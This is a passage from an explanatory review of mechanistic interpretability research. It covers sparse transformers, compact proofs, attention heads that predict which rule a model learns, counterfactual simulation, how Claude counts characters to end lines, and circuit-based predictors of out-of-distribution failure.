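*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up experiment on the same model, gives a small test of prediction. Its author wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English, and trained a single number, the strength of the one subcomponent whose automated label mentioned only German. Training on about four German tokens was enough. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although the author had forgotten to ask for that, whereas ordinary finetuning usually damaged both. The label was a correct guide to which languages would survive, except that Italian was damaged too. A closer look showed that the subcomponent was not purely German.

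Researchers disagree about whether the method will work on larger models. The announcement called parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about, but *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports uninterpretable results and poor editing beyond the four-layer model. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), demonstrations have reached models with about 100 million parameters. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by recovering only the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of data. That could suit a narrow question, but the description then depends on particular inputs again.

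### Training models with few connections

Developers can train a network that is easier to read instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

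They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the team thinks someone could have found the circuit from the weights alone.

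A circuit for closing lists has 7 nodes and 4 connections, and it led to correct predictions about new inputs. The model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Average signal | Model's answer |
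|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens | 0.1 | one bracket (right) |
| Nested list, 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens | 0.2 | two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list, 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket, 2 in 10 tokens | 0.2 | two brackets (wrong) |

The numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that a readable computation can reveal failures outside the familiar cases. However, the team used examples of the task to find the circuit. The circuit's parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without those examples.

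Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and the team does not expect them ever to match the best models. For a fixed number of parameters, removing more connections makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Changing the "quote type" signal in a sparse model then changed the quotation mark that the dense model produced.

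Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that small circuits in weight-sparse models can misrepresent what the models compute. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models one by one, but not in dense models.

### From an explanation to a proof

So far, the evidence for each explanation has come from experiments on a limited number of inputs. In a compact proof, researchers turn the explanation into a guarantee. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, they write a program, the verifier, that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a level of accuracy that the model is certain to reach:

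V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

A mistaken explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false, because the verifier checks the weights.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs would prove its accuracy, but that takes about 16.8 million runs. Now suppose a researcher has worked out that an attention head attends most to the largest number and promotes whatever it attends to. The verifier can check this, in a simplified version of the task, with two tables of 64 × 64 entries:

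1. The first table gives the attention scores. If each number scores at least 3 higher than any smaller one, the largest gets at least 1 / (1 + 3e⁻³), or 87 per cent, of the attention.
2. The second table gives the effect on the output. Suppose full attention to a number adds 10 to that number's output score and changes any other score by at most 2.
3. The right answer then scores at least 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 2 ≈ 8.4, and any wrong answer scores at most 0.13 × 10 + 0.87 × 2 ≈ 3.0.

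The model is therefore right on all 16.8 million inputs, and the proof needed only about 8,000 numbers. A researcher who understood the second table but not the first would have to allow for the head attending entirely to a smaller number, so they could guarantee a correct answer only on the 64 inputs in which all four numbers are equal. Researchers who understand more of the mechanism can prove a tighter bound without running every input.

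Gross and colleagues found the same relationship in their trained models. The more of the mechanism they used, the shorter the proofs became, and tighter bounds indicated more faithful explanations. They barely managed to shorten the part of the proof that covers what the head passes on, and the proofs gave no really new insights into the models. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later used the same method to prove results about group multiplication.

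These are all tiny networks doing tasks with a known right answer. The models that find the largest number have no MLPs or layer normalisation, whereas a language model has both, and has far too many possible inputs to list. Gross and colleagues identified the accumulation of small, unstructured errors as the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each adding or subtracting 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof must cover the case where they all have the same sign, which gives 10. In the example, that would exceed the right answer's lead of 5.4. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for estimates of the typical case. These might be practical for larger models, but they would no longer cover the rare input on which the small effects do have the same sign, as they did for the French contract.

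## Have a model's internals predicted which rule it follows on new inputs?

Researchers have so far produced compact proofs, which cover every input, only for tiny networks. A weaker test is to study a model on familiar inputs, predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and check the prediction. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, recommends testing on new inputs where the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. An explanation based on a real mechanism should correctly predict the model's behaviour on those inputs. Lee and colleagues say that detecting failures of generalisation is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

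### Two rules for brackets

One group of researchers built such a test from strings of brackets. They trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to each string, and the training data fitted two rules equally well:

- **Counting rule.** Yes if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting rule.** Yes if, in addition, every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one.

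To check nesting, one can keep track of the depth at each position j:

depth(j) = opening brackets up to j − closing brackets up to j

In a properly nested string, the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string "())(" has depths of 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule at its third bracket.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
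| (()) | yes | yes | training |
| ((() | no | no | training |
|)( | yes | no | the test only |

All 270 models scored at least 99 per cent on new strings of the two familiar kinds, but their answers on strings like "())(" varied widely. The counting rule accepts all of these strings, as did 66 models, 61 of which had only one layer. The nesting rule rejects all of them. Another 28 models, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90 per cent of them, but only three rejected them all. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples could, in extreme cases, shift a model's accuracy on these strings by more than 90 percentage points.

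Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings, instead answering yes if the string began with an opening bracket. This rule does badly on the training data, so the models must have mainly relied on some other method there. Even a perfect account of how they answered familiar strings could have left out the rule they used on new ones, much as tracing activity on ordinary messages would miss the connection from the dormant feature D.

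### Reading the rule from attention heads

The models gave their answer at a marker at the end of the string, so the team looked at where each attention head attended from that marker. They call a bracket a violation if the depth there is below zero, and they searched for two types of head:

- A **violation-detecting head** consistently favours violations.
- A **sign-matching head** favours violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and the other brackets if it isn't.

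The team required either pattern to hold on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both kinds of bracket. In "()))", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2. The last bracket is a violation, so both types of head would attend mostly to the last two brackets. In "())(((", the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A violation-detecting head would attend to the third bracket, while a sign-matching head would attend to the others.

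Both types of head track depth along the string, which a model needs for nesting but not for counting. The team classified heads using only familiar strings, and expected models with at least one such head to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected most of the new strings, 68 per cent had such a head. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

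The team also tested predictions on models they had set aside. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Has a depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
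| Number of layers, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen models with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best predictions. For models with new settings, the settings were almost useless, but the internals still helped. The summary statistics, such as how concentrated the attention is, predicted slightly better than the heads did, even though they make no reference to nesting. Understanding what a head tracks therefore gave no extra accuracy, although it gave the team a reason to expect the prediction to work.

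### A second test, with questions

The team repeated the test on 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed almost only in their random seeds. A typical training example turned "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

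The team looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 20 per cent of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. On the new sentences, 76 per cent of those 59 models mostly moved the main auxiliary. Of all the models among the 79 that mostly moved it, 85 per cent had such a head.

The heads predicted which rule a model followed only slightly better than a simple guess. The figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models moved the main auxiliary, so predicting this for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Predicting from the heads would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The heads do contain some information, since only about 40 per cent of the models without one moved the main auxiliary.

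### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

These heads can predict a rule without helping the model follow it. The team ablated the attention patterns in the bracket models by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, and sorted the models by how their heads behaved on the new strings. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads became better at it. The sign-matching heads had predicted the nesting rule even though they interfered with it.

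The team suggests that sign-matching heads could be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or could malfunction on new strings. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded structure, but it made these heads more common, so they are unlikely to be useless leftovers from early training.

A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. None of the violation-detecting heads switched the other way. Labels that were correct on familiar strings would therefore have been wrong for many heads on the new ones. The switch also affects the ablation result, because when the team sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to make the models worse at nesting.

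The effects of ablation on familiar strings were a poor guide to its effects on new ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and a model's drop in accuracy on those strings had a correlation of just 0.24 with its change on new ones. The team suspects that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a component that seems unimportant in an ordinary ablation test could be essential on an unusual input. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

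The team based its predictions on single heads, which it read as signs of the whole algorithm. Nobody traced how the models computed their answers. This is good evidence for per-component interpretability, because short descriptions of where individual heads attend helped to predict behaviour on new data. It also counts against Sharkey and colleagues' suggestion that accurate prediction in new situations is arguably impossible without knowing the mechanisms.

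But the method needed many models to establish how reliably a sign-matching head predicts nesting, and the team knew in advance which rules to look for. A company with one large model usually has neither advantage. Tracing the computation would in principle need only that one model, but the experiment gives no evidence that tracing would have worked. Researchers who selected a circuit by ablation on familiar strings would probably have left out many of these heads, because removing them made so little difference on those strings.

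### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict whether one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer each new input correctly. Their method starts from a simple account of how the model does a task, which researchers have already proposed and tested. For example, one task is to determine whether a price falls within a given range. The account of this task has two intermediate variables, which represent whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit.

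The team first finds where the model represents such a variable. They train a projection P, which picks out a few directions in the residual stream, and use it to combine activations from two inputs:

new activation = (I − P) · activation on input 1 + P · activation on input 2

If P has found the right directions, the model should behave as though the variable had its value from input 2 and everything else came from input 1.

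Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same exchange to check new inputs. Take a version of the Mary-and-John task in which the model has to give the name that occurs only once. The intermediate variable is whether that name came first or second. Suppose a new prompt uses the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and the right answer is the second name. The team copies the variable from this prompt into a familiar one about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". If the model computed the variable properly for the poets, it should now answer "John". The score for the new prompt is

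score = share of familiar prompts on which the exchange gives the expected answer

A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two common approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the activations at the prompt's last token to separate right answers from wrong ones. They changed each of five tasks in two ways that should not affect how one solves it. The table gives AUROC for five of the ten changes, with the best version of the confidence score for each.

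| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name occurs once? | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Which country is the city in? | Different language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
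| Avoid revealing Harry Potter knowledge | Longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The probe for the price task beat it when prices had dollar signs, scoring 0.955, but fell to 0.63 with another currency, presumably because it had learned something that went with right answers only in the original format. The team found many features that predicted correctness on familiar inputs but few that still did so on new ones, mostly ones with a causal effect on the answer.

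The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew as the task became harder for the model. In one experiment, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city somewhere else. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and both methods scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The score for confidence dropped to 0.74, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

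This need not contradict the bracket experiment, where heads that worked against a rule still predicted it, because the two experiments compare different things. Across many models, a side effect of learning a rule can be a reliable sign of that rule. But when the comparison is between inputs to a single model, the mechanism is fixed, and there is no particular reason to expect a feature the model doesn't use to keep tracking correctness as the inputs change.

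A causal effect on the answer isn't enough to predict correctness either. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly. For instance, a model could read a price correctly and then compare it wrongly with the limit. A variable's position in the computation therefore matters as well as its influence, which gives some support to the compositional approach.

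The support is limited because the accounts are simple. The account for the multiple-choice exam, which covers 57 subjects, describes only how the model selects an option and includes nothing about law or algebra. Researchers also have to propose an account before they can start. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new input, then again for each familiar prompt, so it can show that an answer is probably wrong but can't predict in advance which kinds of input the model will get wrong.

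Results on harder, less tidy problems have been weaker. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad maths problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different numbers. In their first trials, a probe on the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time (with a margin of error of about 7 points), barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time (with a margin of about 10 points).

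In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. AI agents tried to predict the effects of the edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is discouraging for such tools on realistic inputs, although reading activations is not the same as tracing a computation.

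### How a model knows when to end a line

In a study of line breaks, tracing a model's computation did lead to a successful prediction. Many text files have a maximum line width, and a model that continues such a file must predict where each line ends. People can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

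In their main example, the maximum is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new one. The computation has five steps:

1. **Token length.** The starting vector of each token represents how many characters it has.
2. **Characters so far.** Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last line break.
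3. **Line width.** At each line break, the model counts the characters since the previous break in a similar way.
4. **Characters left.** Later heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare the count with the width.
5. **Decision.** The model compares the characters left with the length of the word it expects next, and predicts a line break if the word is too long.

For a certain number of tokens after a line break, each counting head in step 2 attends only to the break. It then gradually spreads its attention over the tokens of the line. The amount of attention on the break therefore shows roughly how far along the line the model is, without the heads adding up the lengths one by one.

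Suppose a head attends only to the break for the first 8 tokens and has stopped attending to it by the 16th. Tokens average about 4 characters, so the head contributes an estimate of 8 × 4 = 32 characters while it attends fully to the break, and 16 × 4 = 64 once it has stopped. It then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads switch at different points, and the sum of their estimates is much more precise than any one of them. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

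For step 4, the model has to turn two counts into a difference. If each count were a single number, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without ever marking the point where the line is nearly full. The model instead represents each count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. A boundary head can rotate one curve relative to the other. If the curve were a simple circle, its attention score would be

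score = cos(w(width − count − offset))

This is largest when the number of characters left equals the offset. The networks that learned modular addition used a similar method. One boundary head is not enough, because its output can be almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model has several with different offsets, and together they separate all the cases that matter. After finding one such head, the team correctly predicted that the model must have others.

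In step 5, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary the team derived from averages achieved an AUROC of 0.91 on real text.

The team tested this account by changing the model's activations. Replacing the part that represents the count with its average for a different count changed whether the model ended the line. Removing that part substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

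Studying features one at a time was not enough to find this mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features related to line breaks, but could not tell how the features differed by reading the examples that activated them. The features' roles became clear only after the team tested them on artificial text with known line widths. T-Tech looked for the same mechanism in open models in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, and found that automatic labels for single features often miss what the features do in counting.

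### An input that fools the count

The count depends on heads that attend to the last line break, so anything else they attend to should disrupt the count and therefore affect whether the model ends the line.

To find something that would, the team looked at what the counting heads do in a wider range of text. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. These characters separate sections of a diff, so a model might well need to start counting from them. The team then inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. As they had predicted, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly.

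Almost any odd characters might have confused the model, so the team also tried 180 different pairs. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break, originally 0.79, but left it as the most likely next token. A few pairs lowered it much more, and most of these were also common in code, such as ">>" and "}}". In general, the pairs that drew more attention away from the line break lowered its probability more, as the mechanism implies. The illusion also appeared in a task the team had not used to find the mechanism. When they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, inserting "@@" changed its answer.

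This is the clearest case so far of a prediction that depended on composition, but it also needed an observation about single components. To choose the input, the team had to understand how the model counts, which told them that distracting certain heads would affect where a line of prose ends. They also had to know which characters would distract those heads, and they chose "@@" because some of the heads attend to it in code. They predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, and they found the other harmful pairs by trying them.

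The team also did not establish how the model settles on a line width when earlier lines have different lengths, so the mechanism can't be used to predict what the model will do in a document whose width changes halfway through. Tests on familiar line widths may also understate how much the model relies on the character count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing the directions that represent the count had little effect within the familiar range of widths, but caused larger and larger errors as the lines grew wider.

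## Does the overlap or stability of circuits predict where models fail?

Gurnee and colleagues had to work out how a model counts characters before they could make it fail. It takes less work to measure how much the components a model uses on familiar inputs overlap with those it uses on new ones, because this doesn't require working out what either set computes. If the overlap is low, the model may not be applying the method that worked on the familiar inputs.

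### The same sums in digits and in words

Unlike people, language models that can add 44 and 22 often can't add forty-four and twenty-two. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits.

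To find the neurons behind an answer, the team paired every problem with a version in which plus and minus change places, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both and measured its preference between them:

preference = log P(answer to the original) − log P(answer to the flipped version)

They rescaled this preference to be 1 for the original and 0 for the flipped version. Attribution patching then estimated how far each MLP neuron, at the last position of the prompt, could move the preference from 0 towards 1. The method uses whatever answers the model gives, so it needs no answer key and works even for a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

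For each format, the team averaged every neuron's score over the problems and took the top 1 per cent of neurons as the circuit. They then used two measures:

overlap = neurons in both circuits / neurons in at least one of them

loading = sum of the digit circuit's attribution scores on one problem

Overlap compares a whole format with digits, while loading applies to a single problem. The table also gives the number of neurons that two 1,000-neuron circuits would share at each overlap. Two random sets of that size would share about 10.

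| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits | Shared neurons per 1,000 | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 253 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 145 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 129 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models did better on the formats with more overlap, and models with more overlap in English or Spanish tended to be more accurate in that language. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the Italian result could be chance. More capable models might also have both higher overlap and higher accuracy without one explaining the other.

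Loading avoids that difficulty because it is compared across problems within one model. Correctly solved problems had significantly higher loading in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, so for English, loading accounts for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in a typical model (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

Failure was easier to predict than success. The model almost always got a problem wrong if the problem hardly engaged the digit circuit. When the circuit was engaged, the model was more likely to be right but could still fail for other reasons, such as misreading a number word. Some of this asymmetry comes from how often the models fail. Median accuracy in Italian was 6.8 per cent, so always predicting failure would be right about 93 per cent of the time for a typical model.

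De Varda and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing new samples for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so that it answered exactly 80 per cent of the problems correctly in every format. The digit circuit still predicted which verbal problems the model solved, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. Circuits from the verbal formats worked too, so digits are a good starting point mainly because models are good at them. A digit circuit built only from wrongly answered problems predicted almost nothing, although it came from 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the circuit built from right answers. The method therefore needs a format in which the model already does well.

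The team also checked the estimates by intervening on the digit circuit. While a model read the flipped problem, they set the circuit's neurons to their activations from the original problem and measured how much of the original preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, more of it returned on problems that the model solved correctly. The same test with random neurons from the same layers predicted success much less well.

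### Comparison with probes and the model's own uncertainty

A model's output probabilities also contain information about whether it is about to make a mistake. One measure is the entropy of the next token:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum is over all tokens the model could produce next. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and high when many tokens are plausible. Computing it takes one run of the model on the problem, fewer than attribution patching needs.

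On Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with entropy, with the average log-probability of the answer, and with two probes. They trained the probes to recognise correct answers on 2,000 other problems in digits. They then divided the variation in correctness that all five predictors explained together among the individual predictors:

| Format | Share of variation due to loading | Share due to entropy |
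|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy did about as well as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages. It also takes less compute, so it is the better choice if only one of them can be used. Loading still added information in all three languages, and it matched or beat both probes, even though the probes had achieved AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on digits. Huang and colleagues had also seen a probe do well on one format of a task and badly on another.

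In their experiments, though, counterfactual simulation usually beat the model's confidence. It follows a variable with a known role in the computation, while loading adds up neurons whose roles are unknown. This difference may explain why loading did less well against entropy, but the two studies used different tasks and different measures of success.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, and uses the resulting circuit's preference between two answers to predict the original model's errors. The median AUROC was 0.894, against 0.645 for an equally small circuit from the model without this training. But this test counts an error whenever the original model prefers the wrong answer, so the model's own preference would score a perfect 1. The result is evidence that the circuit from the further-trained model imitates the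 original model well, but it gives no reason to use a circuit to find the original model's errors.

### Comparing circuits between kinds of picture

Entropy and loading both require the new problem. A company choosing between image classifiers may want to know which will cope best with a kind of picture it does not yet have. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose to answer this by checking how much a classifier's circuits change between the kinds of picture, or domains, that it was trained on. They calculate their Circuit Alignment Score in five steps:

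1. **Choose neurons.** They add small trainable layers, called adapters, to a pretrained network whose other weights stay fixed. For each class in each domain, such as dogs in photographs, they remove adapter neurons one at a time and keep those that most affect the score for the right class.
2. **Measure connections.** They remove each chosen neuron and record how much the activations of the chosen neurons in the next adapter layer change. They ignore very small effects.
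3. **Compare circuits.** A graph kernel, a function that measures how similar two networks of connections are, gives every pair of circuits a similarity between 0 and 1. Their preferred kernel counts the small branching patterns that the two have in common.
4. **Fill in a table.** The entry S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another.
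5. **Subtract.** With c classes, the score is

CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose there are two classes, dogs and horses, and two domains, photographs and cartoons. Here are made-up similarities for three classifiers, with the photograph circuit first in each pair:

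| Classifier | Dog–dog | Horse–horse | Dog–horse | Horse–dog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Drifting | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Entangled | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15 |

The drifting classifier uses different circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in cartoons. The entangled classifier uses the same circuits when the domain changes, but its circuits for dogs and horses are nearly the same. A score based only on same-class similarity would be as high for the entangled classifier as for the stable one. The final score is the same for both faults, so a user has to look at the table to tell which fault a classifier has.

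Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on 48 classifiers, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. The main dataset contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. For each test they trained on three domains, averaged the score over pairs of those three, and measured accuracy on the fourth. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and that accuracy:

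| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on held-back pictures from the training domains | 0.73 |
| CKA (activation similarity) | 0.58 |
| SVCCA (activation similarity) | 0.23 |
| RSA (activation similarity) | 0.14 |

The score also did well on two harder datasets, with correlations of 0.82 on the one with 65 classes and 0.79 on the one with 345. The comparison with activation similarity is less clear than it looks from the numbers, because the paper describes it in two conflicting ways. In the main text, these three measures are computed from representations of the circuits, but in the appendix they are computed from the activations of the network's second-to-last layer.

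Ordinary accuracy on the training domains is the more useful baseline, since anyone choosing a classifier would already have it. In one test on cartoons, the best of the 48 classifiers was among the top five by circuit score and the top seven by accuracy, so using the circuit score to find it would mean testing only two fewer classifiers.

### What the score needs and what it assumes

In their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues compute the score without data from the new domain, because they extract circuits only for the training domains. They compare these circuits and assume that a classifier whose circuits change little between training domains will also cope with a new one. Their claim that the prediction uses only a trained model's weights is too strong, because finding the circuits takes labelled pictures from at least two domains, and the adapters need training.

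The calculation doesn't use the new domain, so a classifier has the same score whether it will face sketches or X-rays. The score can rank classifiers by how robust they are likely to be, but it can't show which new domain will cause trouble. The table of similarities may show which classes are at risk, such as dogs and horses in the entangled example.

The theory behind the score works differently from the experiments. It defines a classifier's true score as an average over all possible domains, comparing the training domain with each, and supposes that researchers estimate this from M randomly drawn domains. For two classifiers whose true scores differ by m, the chance that the estimates rank them in the wrong order is at most

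σ² / (M m²)

where σ measures how much the difference varies from domain to domain. If m and σ are both 0.1, the limit is one in three with three domains and one in ten with ten. So the estimated ranking approaches the true ranking by circuit score as the number of domains grows.

To infer accuracy from circuit scores, the team must also assume monotonicity, which means that whenever one classifier is more accurate than another on average across domains, it also has the higher true score. They acknowledge that they have not proved this. They argue only that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every domain must keep its circuits for each class similar across domains and distinct from those for other classes. This does not show that a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time must have a higher score than one that is right 75 per cent of the time.

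Exceptions are easy to imagine. If every training domain shows fish in people's hands, a classifier that recognises fish by the fingers could use the same fish circuit across those domains and score highly, yet fail on a sketch of a fish in a river. Another classifier might use different circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in cartoons, and classify both correctly. Stability across training domains is reassuring only if those domains vary the cues that a model might wrongly rely on, such as the fingers.

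The measured correlations suggest that the assumption holds roughly for these 48 classifiers. They don't mean that it holds exactly, since exact agreement would give a correlation of 1 with enough domains. There are also two reasons to think 0.88 may be optimistic. The settings that the team used are the ones at which the correlation with accuracy on the new domains was highest. Keeping 5 neurons per layer instead of 30 lowered it to 0.71, and keeping 164 lowered it to 0.83. (The team also justifies its choice by the point at which adding neurons stops improving the circuit's own accuracy much.)

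The second reason is that the classifiers fall into groups by training method. Those trained with a method designed to find rules that hold in every domain had higher scores and higher accuracy than those trained in the ordinary way. The training method alone could have predicted part of the ranking, much as the training settings did for the bracket models, and Banerjee and colleagues did not compare their score with such a prediction. However, their score also ranked different architectures trained by the same method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, so it does more than identify the method.

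Noise in finding the circuits is a smaller worry. Two circuits extracted from different pictures of the same domain differed by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits from different domains differed by about 0.50.

If pictures from the new domain are available, even without labels, researchers can compare circuits directly on them. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived two measures that do this for vision transformers, one for choosing a model and one for monitoring it after release. They report that these beat earlier measures by an average of 13.4 and 34.1 per cent respectively. In Banerjee's tests, the monitoring measure reached a correlation of 0.98 on the seven-class dataset, against 0.91 for the Circuit Alignment Score on the same type of model. But it also needed examples of changed domains for calibration, and its advantage disappeared on the two larger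 datasets.

### Stable circuits in arithmetic and logic

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether a model uses the same circuit throughout a task. Instead of deciding which connections belong to a circuit, Sun gives every connection e between attention heads and MLP blocks an importance:

c(e) = average increase in the model's loss when e is removed

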